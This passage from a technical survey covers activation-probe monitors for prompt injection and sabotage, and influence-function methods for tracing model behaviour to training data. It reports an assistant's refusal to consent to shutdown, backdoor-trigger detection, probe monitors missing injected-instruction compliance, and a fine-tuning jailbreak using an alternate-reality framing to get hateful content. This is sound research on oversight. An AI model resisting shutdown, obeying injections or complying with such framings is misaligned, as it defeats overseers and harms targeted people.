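A rate per request can be misleading for an agent, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic as saying that safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, but a session can be one short question or eight hours of autonomous work.

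Gao (2026) calculates how false alarms accumulate in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. If each step of a harmless task has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40% over ten steps (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 64% over twenty. An operator who wants to interrupt at most 5% of harmless tasks therefore has to set the threshold based on false alarms across whole tasks.

This requires enough harmless tasks for calibration. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among n independent harmless tasks. The threshold is too low only if all n scores fall in the lowest 95% of the distribution, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. That probability first drops below 5% at n = 59. With fewer tasks, no observed score can serve as a threshold with 95% confidence. One of Gao's four tests had only 23 harmless tasks, so the method set no threshold and raised no alarms.

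Even with enough calibration data, a probe with a good AUROC could fail at its chosen threshold. Gao tested probes on AgentDojo that used a Qwen2.5-7B agent's activations, taken just after it received an injected tool result, to predict whether it would carry out the injection. A probe on activations averaged over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the injection at least once in ten runs. A probe on the last token detected two. With the limit set at 10%, the last-token probe raised false alarms in 18.7% of cases, because scores in the test were distributed differently from those in the calibration data.

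This was a demanding test of one small model, and a case counted as a false alarm if any of its harmless attempts triggered an alarm. Results were better on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes prompts, where a monitor combining a probe with features of the wording had an AUROC of 0.957. At the 5% setting, it caught 64% of positives, compared with 38% for the wording features alone.

Other researchers are trying to make the activations more informative. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* had already tested a probe that reads the last token of an added question about whether the prompt contains harmful biological information. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents. The monitor makes a temporary copy of the model's stored state, adds an instruction after the user's message in that copy, reads the activations, and discards the copy.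 This way, the model doesn't have to process the whole prompt again, and the instruction doesn't affect its reply.

Probes can also monitor an agent for harm that no attacker requested. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used them to detect sabotage by the model. They outperformed every text monitor that read only the agent's actions, cost far less to run, and did not need the model's written reasoning. The paper recommends such probes for any deployment of a potentially risky model, such as one with strong hacking skills, but found that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

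## Influence functions on a 52-billion-parameter model

Researchers can use influence functions to trace a model's answer or habit back to its training data. These functions estimate, without retraining the model, the effect of removing an example from that data. In 2023, Anthropic applied them to a language model with 52 billion parameters. The largest models they had been applied to before were image models with 300 million. Researchers still disagree about how closely the estimates match what training does.

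### Deriving the formula

Training adjusts the parameters θ to minimise the total loss on the training data. At the minimum, the gradient of the total loss is zero, since otherwise a small step could lower the loss further. Suppose we slightly increase the weight of one training example z, from 1 to 1 + ε. The total gradient at the old parameters becomes ε∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, so the parameters must change to bring the total gradient back to zero.

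How far they move depends on the curvature of the loss. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the rate at which each part of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. Moving the parameters by Δθ changes the gradient by about HΔθ. This has to cancel ε∇L(z), so

Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Let f be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer. Multiplying by its gradient, ∇f, converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the output. Per unit of extra weight,

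influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Removing z corresponds to ε = −1, which reverses the sign.

If the loss in the y = wx example is half the squared error, H is the sum of the squared x values, which is 6. At w = 2.5, the gradient of the loss on the point (1, 5) is (2.5 − 5) × 1 = −2.5. The answer to the query is 3w, so its gradient is 3. The influence is −3 × (−2.5)/6 = 1.25, so the formula predicts that removing the point lowers the answer by 1.25.

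Removing the point also lowers the Hessian from 6 to 5, so the true fall is 3 × 2.5/5 = 1.5. The error is larger for (2, 4), which contributes 4 of the 6 units of curvature. The formula predicts that removing it raises the answer by 1, but the true rise is 3. The formula therefore ranks (1, 5) as the point with the largest effect, when (2, 4) is. In a very large training set, one text usually contributes little to the curvature, so this error matters less, but neural networks have other problems.

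### Approximating the inverse Hessian

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so with 52 billion parameters it has about 2.7 billion trillion entries, far too many to store. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that the computation needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

A neural network's Hessian H may also have no usable inverse, because training usually stops before reaching a minimum and the loss is flat in many directions. Researchers therefore replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, an approximation that never has negative curvature. They also add a small constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction so that it is never zero.

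Researchers save a great deal of work by computing the vector (G + λI)⁻¹∇f once for each query, where I is the identity matrix, and then taking its dot product with the gradient of every candidate training text. An older algorithm, LiSSA, finds this vector through repeated small corrections. It starts again for every query and may need thousands of corrections, each taking at least as much work as computing a gradient.

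EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) does most of its computation once per model. It ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, the gradient from one token is the product of two vectors, the layer's input activation and the gradient with respect to its output. If these two vectors were statistically independent, two small matrices, one for each vector, could replace the layer's large curvature matrix.

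A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its curvature matrix has 16 trillion entries. The two small matrices have 1 million and 16 million entries, and inverting them gives an approximate inverse of the large one.

The two vectors are not independent, so EK-FAC makes a correction. The small matrices define 4 million directions in the space of weights, and EK-FAC measures the curvature along each from sampled gradients. To apply the inverse, it splits the query's gradient into these directions, divides each part by the measured curvature plus λ, and adds the parts back together. Directions in which the loss curves steeply then count for less. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), this favours training examples specific to a concept over those that disturb the model broadly.

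### Choosing the training texts to score

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied EK-FAC to four models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Many of the queries were answers from an Anthropic chat assistant, including one in which it refused to consent to being shut down. The assistant was a larger, fine-tuned model, while the four models had only been through pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. The results therefore help explain how such an answer became possible, but not why the assistant gave it.

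The researchers used only the parameters of the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. These layers contain most of the parameters, but the method misses any influence that passes through attention.

EK-FAC makes the inverse manageable, but the method still requires a gradient for each candidate text. Computing these for the whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining, and a simple implementation would repeat this for every query. Grosse and colleagues first tried preselecting 10,000 sequences per query with TF-IDF, a search technique that matches shared words and gives rare ones more weight. This misses any text that influences an answer without sharing its vocabulary.

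For most of their results, they instead scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens each. They computed each training gradient once and compared it with many queries at once. They compressed the query gradients so that hundreds would fit in memory, which barely changed the scores. They estimated that scanning about 5 million sequences would usually find as many highly influential texts as TF-IDF did. Even 10 million sequences were only a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed some texts more influential than any they found. Later methods such as TrackStar and LoRIF store compressed gradients for the training texts, so a new query does not require another scan.

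### Abstraction, sparsity and word order

The most influential training texts changed greatly with the size of the model. When the query was the assistant's refusal to be shut down, the top 20 sequences for the 810-million-parameter model shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. One was a political article about a government with "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a human crew prepares to abandon a computer called Hal. Another influential sequence described a man close to death in a desert.

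Other queries followed the same pattern. For a word problem about a girl selling clips, one influential text for the smallest model was a legal document about clips in an elevator accident, while the influential texts for the largest model included worked mathematics. In the smallest model, English texts had almost no influence on the Korean and Turkish versions of two queries, but their influence grew with model size. When Grosse and colleagues calculated influence using only the middle third of the layers, the top texts tended to be the most abstract.

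The published examples look somewhat more sensible than the raw rankings. Sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens often seemed irrelevant, so Grosse and colleagues marked them as spurious and usually showed the highest-ranked text that remained. They did not know whether the excluded texts reflected errors in the method or real influence.

Influence was concentrated in a small share of the training sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. An influence score of 1 would mean that adding one copy of a text to the training data multiplies the probability of the answer by about 2.7. In eight queries on the largest model, no text reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1, which corresponds to raising the probability by about 10%. The answers therefore seem to draw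 on many texts.

Grosse and colleagues used six queries containing famous passages, such as the Gettysburg Address, to check that the method could recognise memorised text. The top results always contained the exact passage. The researchers found no clear copying in the assistant's ordinary answers. The training texts that most influenced its statements about shutdown and seeking power suggested that it was imitating stories and articles about AI. The researchers could not rule out planning, because an ability to plan might come from so many texts that none would stand out.

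Word order had a surprisingly large effect on influence. Grosse and colleagues wrote artificial training texts and calculated their influence on the query "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Texts that mentioned the office before the name had a strong influence, even when reworded. Texts that began with the name had much less, and deleting the office from them made no difference, so their remaining influence came from the name alone. In a translation example, putting the Chinese before the English reduced the influence score from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Chinese text by itself.

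This may be because a transformer's lower layers represent the words it has already read, while its upper layers form detailed predictions. Training on one order may then update different parameters from those the other order needs. But these scores were calculated for texts the model never trained on, and Grosse and colleagues accept that full training might teach a model both orders in ways the formula misses.

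### What the estimates approximate

Earlier researchers had found that influence functions often predicted leave-one-out retraining poorly in neural networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the formula answers a different question. They traced the disagreement to five causes:

- Retraining usually starts from new random parameters and can arrive at a different solution, while the formula describes a change from the trained parameters.
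- Damping penalises movement away from the trained parameters, which ordinary retraining does not.
- If the original training stopped early, further training without the example also improves the fit to all the other data.
- The formula treats the network as linear near its current parameters.
- Algorithms only approximate the inverse.

The different starting points, the damping and the unfinished training caused most of the disagreement on every task. In most networks, the errors from the linear approximation and the inexact inverse were at least ten times smaller.

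Bae and colleagues then defined a quantity that the formula does approximate well, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters that minimise

average D(new outputs, old outputs) + ε L(z) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

θₛ stands for the trained parameters, and D measures how far the model's predictions on the training data have moved. A positive ε pushes the model to fit z better, and a negative one pushes it to fit worse. The other two terms keep its predictions and parameters near their old values. For a very small ε, the damped Gauss-Newton formula gives the exact rate of change, as *Steering by Influence* also notes.

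Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the PBRF rather than against retrained models. On several small networks and the 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and better than a simple product of gradients did. So the curvature correction helps, and EK-FAC is faster than LiSSA with little loss of accuracy. They did not run this check on the 52-billion-parameter model.

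The reply explains the earlier failures, but it also means that influence scores estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than the result of retraining. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is enough for tasks such as finding influential or mislabelled examples. A developer who wants to know whether deleting a text would remove a behaviour needs to know the result of retraining, and Grosse and colleagues leave open how well the PBRF represents it.

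### The linear datamodeling score

The randomness of training can hide the effect of a single text, so researchers usually retrain on random subsets of the data instead. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* (2023) introduced. For subsets S₁, …, Sₘ, researchers compute

LDS = rank correlation between (sum of the scores in Sⱼ) and (output of the model trained on Sⱼ)

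They then average the result over many queries. A score of 1 means the sums rank the retrained models correctly, and 0 means the sums are unrelated to the correct ranking.

The toy model has three subsets of two points. The influence scores are −0.25 for the point (1, 2), −1 for (2, 4) and 1.25 for (1, 5).

| Points kept | Sum of scores | Predicted answer | Answer after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
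| (1, 2) and (2, 4) | −1.25 | 6.25 | 6 |
| (2, 4) and (1, 5) | 0.25 | 7.75 | 7.8 |
| (1, 2) and (1, 5) | 1 | 8.5 | 10.5 |

The order is right, so the LDS is 1, even though the last prediction is too low by 2. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that rank correlation does not test whether predicted changes have the right size.

Each retrained model provides only one observation for the correlation. The library *dattri* (2024) uses 50 models, each trained on a random half of the data. Random variation in training also lowers the measured correlation, so researchers may train several models on each subset and average their outputs. Suppose the scores have a true correlation of 0.8 with the average outcome, but half of the variance between single models is noise. The measured correlation would be about 0.57 with one model per subset and 0.73 with five.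 Training five models on each of 50 subsets takes 250 training runs.

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) develops statistical corrections for this noise, but they still require retrained models. Grosse and colleagues estimate that pretraining a large model costs millions of dollars, so researchers are unlikely to repeat it 50 times as a test. They use small models or fine-tuning instead, and benchmarks such as DATE-LM test attribution through practical tasks.

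### Errors along the training run

Trajectory-based methods, such as TracIn, follow an example's effect through training instead of using only the finished model. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested these methods by repeating a training run with the same data in the same order, omitting one example from one update, and measuring the change in the final loss. Keeping the data and order the same removes most of the randomness from retraining.

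The usual estimate starts with the parameter shift the example caused at its own training step. To track how later training shrinks or amplifies this shift, the estimate multiplies it by I − ηH for every later step, where η is the learning rate and H is the curvature at that step.

Existing methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers mostly train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter and carries momentum between steps. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW. The table gives each version's rank correlation with the results of retraining.

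| Model | Learning rate | AdamW version | Plain gradient descent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| GPT-2 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |

Matching the optimiser helped in every case, but the scores for Llama were still poor at the higher learning rate. Most of the remaining error came from the linear approximation, which is less accurate for larger steps, and this error builds up over the rest of the run. Scores for examples seen early in training are therefore less reliable. This is discouraging for pretraining, where most examples are followed by a very large number of further training steps.

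Deng and colleagues also found a way to estimate the size of each example's error without retraining. On their small test networks, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors. Their results do not measure the accuracy of EK-FAC, which avoids accumulated errors because it ignores the path of training.

### Known causes in fine-tuning data

A method could pick out the right examples even if it predicts the effects of retraining imperfectly. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this by fine-tuning two 7-billion-parameter models on data in which they considered the right examples known. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

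One task tested whether each method traced harmful answers to 20 harmful examples mixed with varying numbers of harmless ones. In another task, the model classified emotions, transformed sentences or solved arithmetic problems, and the right source was any training example of the same category. The last task used backdoors, trigger phrases that cause harmful behaviour, and the right source was any example with the same trigger.

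The comparison included LiSSA, an approximation called DataInf, and the product of gradients without curvature correction. RepSim, a much simpler method, measures how similar the model's activations are for the query and the training example. The table gives the percentage of queries on Llama-2 7B for which the top-ranked example was correct.

| Task | Gradients only | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
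| Harmful data, 50% of examples | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful data, 8% of examples | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Sentence transformations | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Backdoors, one trigger | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Backdoors, five triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

Picking at random would have been right 8% of the time, because harmful examples made up 8% of the data. LiSSA did far worse, so its scores must have consistently favoured harmless examples.

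One of three explanations Li and colleagues offer is that damping can overwhelm the curvature. If most directions have almost no curvature, (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to a constant times the identity matrix, and the correction has almost no effect. This fits the nearly identical results for LiSSA and gradients alone. The effect depends on the amount of damping, however, and Grosse and colleagues found that the correction helped. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (2026) avoids the inverse by averaging over parameter settings near the trained ones, but its method has only been applied to models of up to about 3 billion parameters.

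Another explanation is that the theory requires fine-tuning to have converged, and it is hard to tell when it has. The accuracy of the influence scores was unstable during fine-tuning, while RepSim's stayed high.

Li and colleagues' final explanation, which they regard as the most fundamental, is that changes in parameters need not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and fine-tuning on harmful data both moved Llama-2's parameters by a distance of 0.13, but the harmless data changed the success rate of harmful requests by 0.24 percentage points and the harmful data changed it by 90.71. This argument seems weaker than the other two. The influence formula multiplies the movement by the gradient of the output, so two movements of the same length can have very different scores.

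The choice of correct answers also favours RepSim. For emotions and sentence transformations, Li and colleagues assumed that examples of the same category had the most influence, and a similarity measure will naturally find those. However, when they fine-tuned new models on the examples each method selected, RepSim's selections worked better on these two tasks. The assumption is much safer for harmful data, because fine-tuning on harmless examples alone left the success rate of harmful requests at 0.48%, while fine-tuning on a mix of harmful and harmless examples raised it to 90.48%. The influence methods' failure on harmful data is therefore hard to dismiss, though the study did not test EK-FAC or pretraining.

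### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and studied whether they declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their influence on this behaviour and selected 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking. They then retrained the models to test the effect of the selected examples.

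They then retrained each model after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight, or replacing their responses with ones that either declined to answer or encouraged answering. Every run used the same starting model and data order. For comparison, the researchers made the same changes to randomly chosen examples.

The formula predicts the effect of changing an example's weight, so deleting and upweighting examples test it most directly. Both had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and trying other weights produced no consistent pattern. Rewriting the same examples had large effects in the intended direction, much larger than rewriting random ones.

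Luo and colleagues found a similar contrast for safety on the 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the model's scores on two sets of harmful requests, where a higher score is safer. The influence-based selection contains the examples that should most encourage refusal.

| Change | Examples chosen by | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.841 | 0.792 |
| Deleted | Influence | 0.825 | 0.784 |
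| Deleted | Chance | 0.806 | 0.763 |
| Weight doubled | Influence | 0.816 | 0.779 |
| Weight doubled | Chance | 0.853 | 0.793 |
| Rewritten to favour refusal | Influence | 0.859 | 0.880 |
| Rewritten to favour refusal | Chance | 0.844 | 0.795 |
| Rewritten to oppose refusal | Influence | 0.416 | 0.334 |
| Rewritten to oppose refusal | Chance | 0.631 | 0.346 |

Doubling the weight of the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal should have raised safety, but it reduced it. Deleting them reduced safety less than deleting random examples did. Rewriting examples worked, but on WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples to oppose refusal reduced safety almost as much as rewriting influential ones. Rewriting influential examples to favour refusal also cut the model's XSTest score from 0.516 to 0.252, apparently because the model refused harmless requests more often.

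The success of rewriting suggests that the ranking finds examples relevant to the behaviour. Many of the selected examples in the main experiment involved unanswerable questions, including some where the original response should have declined to answer but did not. The success of rewriting does not validate the formula, because a new response has a new gradient, which the original score does not predict.

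Deleting examples may not remove a behaviour, because the model can still learn it from others. Rewriting an example trains the model to do the opposite of what it learns from the remaining data. An investigator could therefore use influence scores to find texts worth reading, but would have to retrain the model to find out whether deleting them removes the fault.

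## TrackStar and LoRIF: storing gradients for a whole training set

Grosse and colleagues had to scan the training data again for every new batch of queries. For a large language model, computing gradients for the whole training set often costs more than a million dollars, according to Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*. They proposed computing the gradients once, compressing them and keeping them on disk. Each new query then requires computing only its own gradient and comparing it with the stored ones.

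The gradients are far too large to store uncompressed. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a single gradient takes up 16 gigabytes (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*), so gradients for 365 million passages would take up almost 6 million terabytes. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind stored compressed gradients for that many passages in 87 terabytes.

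### Shrinking a gradient by projection

The usual way to compress a gradient is random projection, which multiplies it by a matrix of random numbers to produce a much shorter vector. The dot product of two shortened vectors is approximately the dot product of the original gradients. Longer vectors make the approximation more accurate but take more storage.

For a model with 8 billion parameters and vectors of about 4,000 numbers, the random matrix alone would take up 128 terabytes. Choe and colleagues' method, LoGRA, avoids this by using the same structure as EK-FAC. Each token's gradient in a layer is the product of two vectors, and LoGRA shortens the two vectors separately before multiplying them.

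A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a full gradient of 16.8 million numbers. LoGRA could shorten each vector to 64 numbers and multiply the shortened vectors to get a 64 × 64 matrix of 4,096 numbers. It adds up these small matrices over all the tokens and never computes the full gradient. The random matrices then take up about 1 gigabyte instead of 128 terabytes. On Llama 3 8B and a dataset of a billion tokens, LoGRA had up to 6,500 times the throughput of EK-FAC.

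### TrackStar on a pretraining corpus

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied this idea to a complete pretraining corpus. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the English part of C4, a collection of web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Their method, TrackStar, processes each gradient in four steps:

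1. It divides each number by the typical size of the gradient for that parameter, so that a few parameters with large gradients don't dominate.
2. It projects the result to 65,536 numbers, using the same two-sided method as LoGRA.
3. It corrects for curvature, which it estimates from the gradients of both the training passages and the queries. Including the queries gives less weight to whatever they all share, such as the wording of a question template.
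4. It scales the vector to a length of 1.

The influence score is the dot product of the two resulting vectors. The last step proved crucial, because long, irrelevant passages tend to have large gradients and would otherwise rank near the top.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on 5,415 factual prompts, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". They compared it with BM25, a standard keyword search based on TF-IDF, and with Gecko, a model that compares texts by meaning.

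One of their two measures was how often at least one of the top ten passages stated the fact, as judged by another language model. In a manual check, this judge was wrong on 13% of the passages it accepted and 11% of those it rejected.

The other measure, the tail-patch score, estimates how much a passage changes the model's prediction. The researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They averaged this change over the top ten passages for each prompt.

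| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |
| TrackStar without curvature correction | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar without curvature correction or scaling | 1.5% | 0.04 |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but much worse at finding passages that change the model's prediction. A separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, in which the supporting sentences were known, showed the same contrast. Training on the known supporting sentences raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, while training on the sentences TrackStar retrieved raised it by 0.90.

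That test also showed that using a small pool of candidates can greatly overstate how well a method works. The older gradient method TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 with 300 distractors per fact, but only 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million sentences. Mean reciprocal rank averages one divided by the position of the first correct result, so 1 is perfect.

### Why gradients miss passages that state the fact

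Many of TrackStar's top passages support an answer without stating it. For the prompt that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about an Ethiopian-born professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. For "Disneyland is named after", it explained that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model may guess from such associations when it knows little about the person or place. Other results were noise, such as a podcast announcement for the prompt that Cadillac was formed in Detroit.

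However, the tail-patch test favors methods like TrackStar. Like TracIn, TrackStar scores a passage by roughly the effect of one small training step on it, which is also what the test measures. The test also starts after the model has trained on the whole corpus twice. If the model already predicts a fact well by then, another step on a passage may have little effect, even if the model originally learned the fact from that passage.

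*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* avoids this problem by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the output of a new function that always returns the same value. Only the documents about that function could have taught the model the answer. BM25 still found these documents reliably, while TrackStar and LoGRA found fewer than 35% of them, so the gradient methods missed real causes. Invented function names are ideal for keyword search, though, and BM25 may do worse when a source uses different words from the query.

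The paper traces much of the failure to how gradient methods combine tokens. The usual loss gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the token that states it counts for only a hundredth as much as it would without this factor, and the rest of the document outweighs it.

The researchers tried two changes. They removed the factor by taking the gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and they counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with decoy documents, a simple gradient product found 1% of the right documents. It found 35% with the factor removed, 30% with only the top tokens counted, and 100% with both changes. Across several methods and datasets, the two changes together improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

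Removing the factor also improved results by up to 4.9 times in a retraining test on an existing benchmark of real facts. The factor is easy to remove when building a store. Selecting the top tokens is harder, because a store with one vector per passage has already added the tokens together.

### Low-rank storage in LoRIF

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reduces the size of the store further. It uses the same projection as LoGRA, which gives each training example a small matrix for every layer. LoRIF approximates each matrix by the product of one column and one row (a rank-one approximation) and stores only those two vectors.

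For example, a matrix with the rows (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (3, 6, 9) is exactly the column (1, 2, 3) times the row (1, 2, 3), so six numbers can replace nine. The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A 32 × 32 matrix has 1,024 numbers, but a column and a row of 32 numbers each have only 64 in total. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) gives this figure of 64 for its simplified version of LoRIF.

Real gradients do not fit this pattern exactly, because they are sums over many tokens. On GPT-2 small and OLMo-3-7B, the rank-one version kept only 30% to 39% of the matrix's sum of squares. The method can still be more accurate for the same storage, because it allows a much larger projection. A rank-one version of a 512 × 512 matrix takes 1,024 numbers, the same as a full 32 × 32 matrix. Li and colleagues found that enlarging the projection improved accuracy more than storing extra columns and rows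 did.

A larger projection makes the curvature correction harder, since its matrix needs a row and a column for every number in the projected gradient. For some layers of GPT-2 small, this matrix would exceed 80 gigabytes. LoRIF therefore estimates curvature only in the directions where the training gradients are largest (256 per layer for OLMo-3-7B) and uses a constant for the rest.

The table compares LoRIF with LoGRA on two larger models. The training data were 2.2 million fine-tuning examples for OLMo-3-7B and 3.8 million for Apertus-70B. Each model has two LoRIF rows, one for a small store and one for a large store.

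| Model | Method | Storage, GiB | Seconds for 1,000 queries | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGRA | 1,639 | 782 | 0.546 |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, small | 81 | 36 | 0.495 |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, large | 647 | 470 | 0.986 |
| Apertus-70B | LoGRA | 1,815 | 1,088 | 0.177 |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, small | 334 | 223 | 0.262 |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, large | 1,335 | 844 | 0.391 |

On OLMo-3-7B, the small version came close to LoGRA's score with a twentieth of LoGRA's storage, and the large version scored 1.8 times as high with less than half the storage. These scores are not comparable with TrackStar's because Li and colleagues took one training step on all the top examples together and chose the step size by hand.

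The times in the table also leave out building the store. With either method, this took about 70 hours on one H200 processor for OLMo-3-7B and 180 to 200 hours on two for Apertus-70B. LoRIF speeds up the queries but not computing the gradients.

GPT-2 small is small enough that Li and colleagues could retrain it to check each method's predictions. LoRIF's best linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.343, compared with 0.312 for LoGRA and 0.262 for TrackStar. EK-FAC reached 0.394 without compressing the gradients, but it took 20 hours to answer 487 queries, while LoRIF took less than five minutes. Li and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they removed 50 randomly chosen examples one at a time and averaged the results over 50 random seeds, which required 2,550 training runs. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA.

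Heo and colleagues have since compressed gradients further. Their method selects the directions that matter most for influence scores, then stores only the sign of each number, plus one scale factor per layer component. Sixteen kilobytes can hold about 8,000 half-precision numbers or roughly 130,000 signs. On OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, storing less than 16 kilobytes per example gave results competitive with methods that stored over 100 times as much. For these models, however, Heo and colleagues measured how well the compressed scores reproduced uncompressed influence scores, and scores that match closely would also reproduce any errors in the influence functions.

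### A jailbreak in the fine-tuning data

Li and colleagues also used LoRIF to audit OLMo-3-7B's fine-tuning data. They looked for training examples that both LoRIF and LoGRA ranked first for many queries but that RepSim, which compares activations, did not retrieve.

One such example is a jailbreak. The user describes an alternate reality in which society accepts "vanilla criticism" and asks for a monologue against LGBTQ+ people, supposedly just to document a character's views. The assistant reasons that it needs to be careful, then adds a disclaimer and writes the monologue.

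The queries that led to this example, none of them jailbreaks, included a request to write about the psychological effects of verbal abuse and a legal question about negligence. RepSim retrieved examples on similar topics, but training on those had much less effect on the model's answers. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a general habit of answering sensitive requests with a disclaimer and then complying.

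This is a useful lead for an auditor, who could rewrite the assistant's reply and test the model again. But Li and colleagues did not retrain the model without the example, and they picked this case because it was prominent. Unlike TrackStar, LoRIF also does not scale gradients to equal length, so an example with an unusually large gradient could rank first for many unrelated queries.

Even LoRIF's top-ranked example is often useless to a human reader. A language model judged the top result for 1,000 queries on OLMo-3-7B and rated 17.8% of LoRIF's results completely irrelevant, compared with 31.7% of LoGRA's. RepSim's results were more relevant than LoGRA's on average, but its tail-patch score was only 0.144, so the gap Chang and colleagues found between relevance and influence also appears in fine-tuning data.

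### Bergson and dattri-LLM

Two open-source libraries released in 2026 make these methods available without months of engineering. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides the first public implementation of TrackStar. It can build a gradient store or, if disk space is short, stream through the training data and save only the scores for queries chosen in advance. It can also record gradients during training, which adds an estimated 17% to the running time. On one machine with eight A100 processors, it could compare gradients for a model with 72 billion parameters, but it could run EK-FAC only on models with up to 14 billion.

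Quirke and colleagues also measured how much less accurate the faster methods are. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times on different subsets. TrackStar's LDS was 0.184 and EK-FAC's was 0.257, while a method called MAGIC reached 0.983. MAGIC works backwards through every step of training to calculate how each example affected the result. This requires a training run that can be repeated exactly, so someone who has only the finished model can't use it.

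The other library, *dattri-LLM*, came out in September. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that it has, on average, 3.2 times the throughput of the fastest competing library. It saves work by choosing, for each layer and operation, whether to compute the full gradient or keep the two sets of vectors whose product gives it. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, keeping the vectors takes less memory if the text is shorter than 2,048 tokens.

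On a 3-billion-parameter model, dattri-LLM needed about 14% of the memory Bergson used for EK-FAC and similar calculations. Part of this difference arises because dattri-LLM used projection to compress its curvature matrices, while Bergson used full ones. Liu and colleagues also ran their library on a 110-billion-parameter model using four H200 processors. In a test on GPT-2 with only 512 short training sequences, the library's best method had a rank correlation of 0.845 with leave-one-out retraining, compared with 0.833 for MAGIC.

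### Training on the output instead

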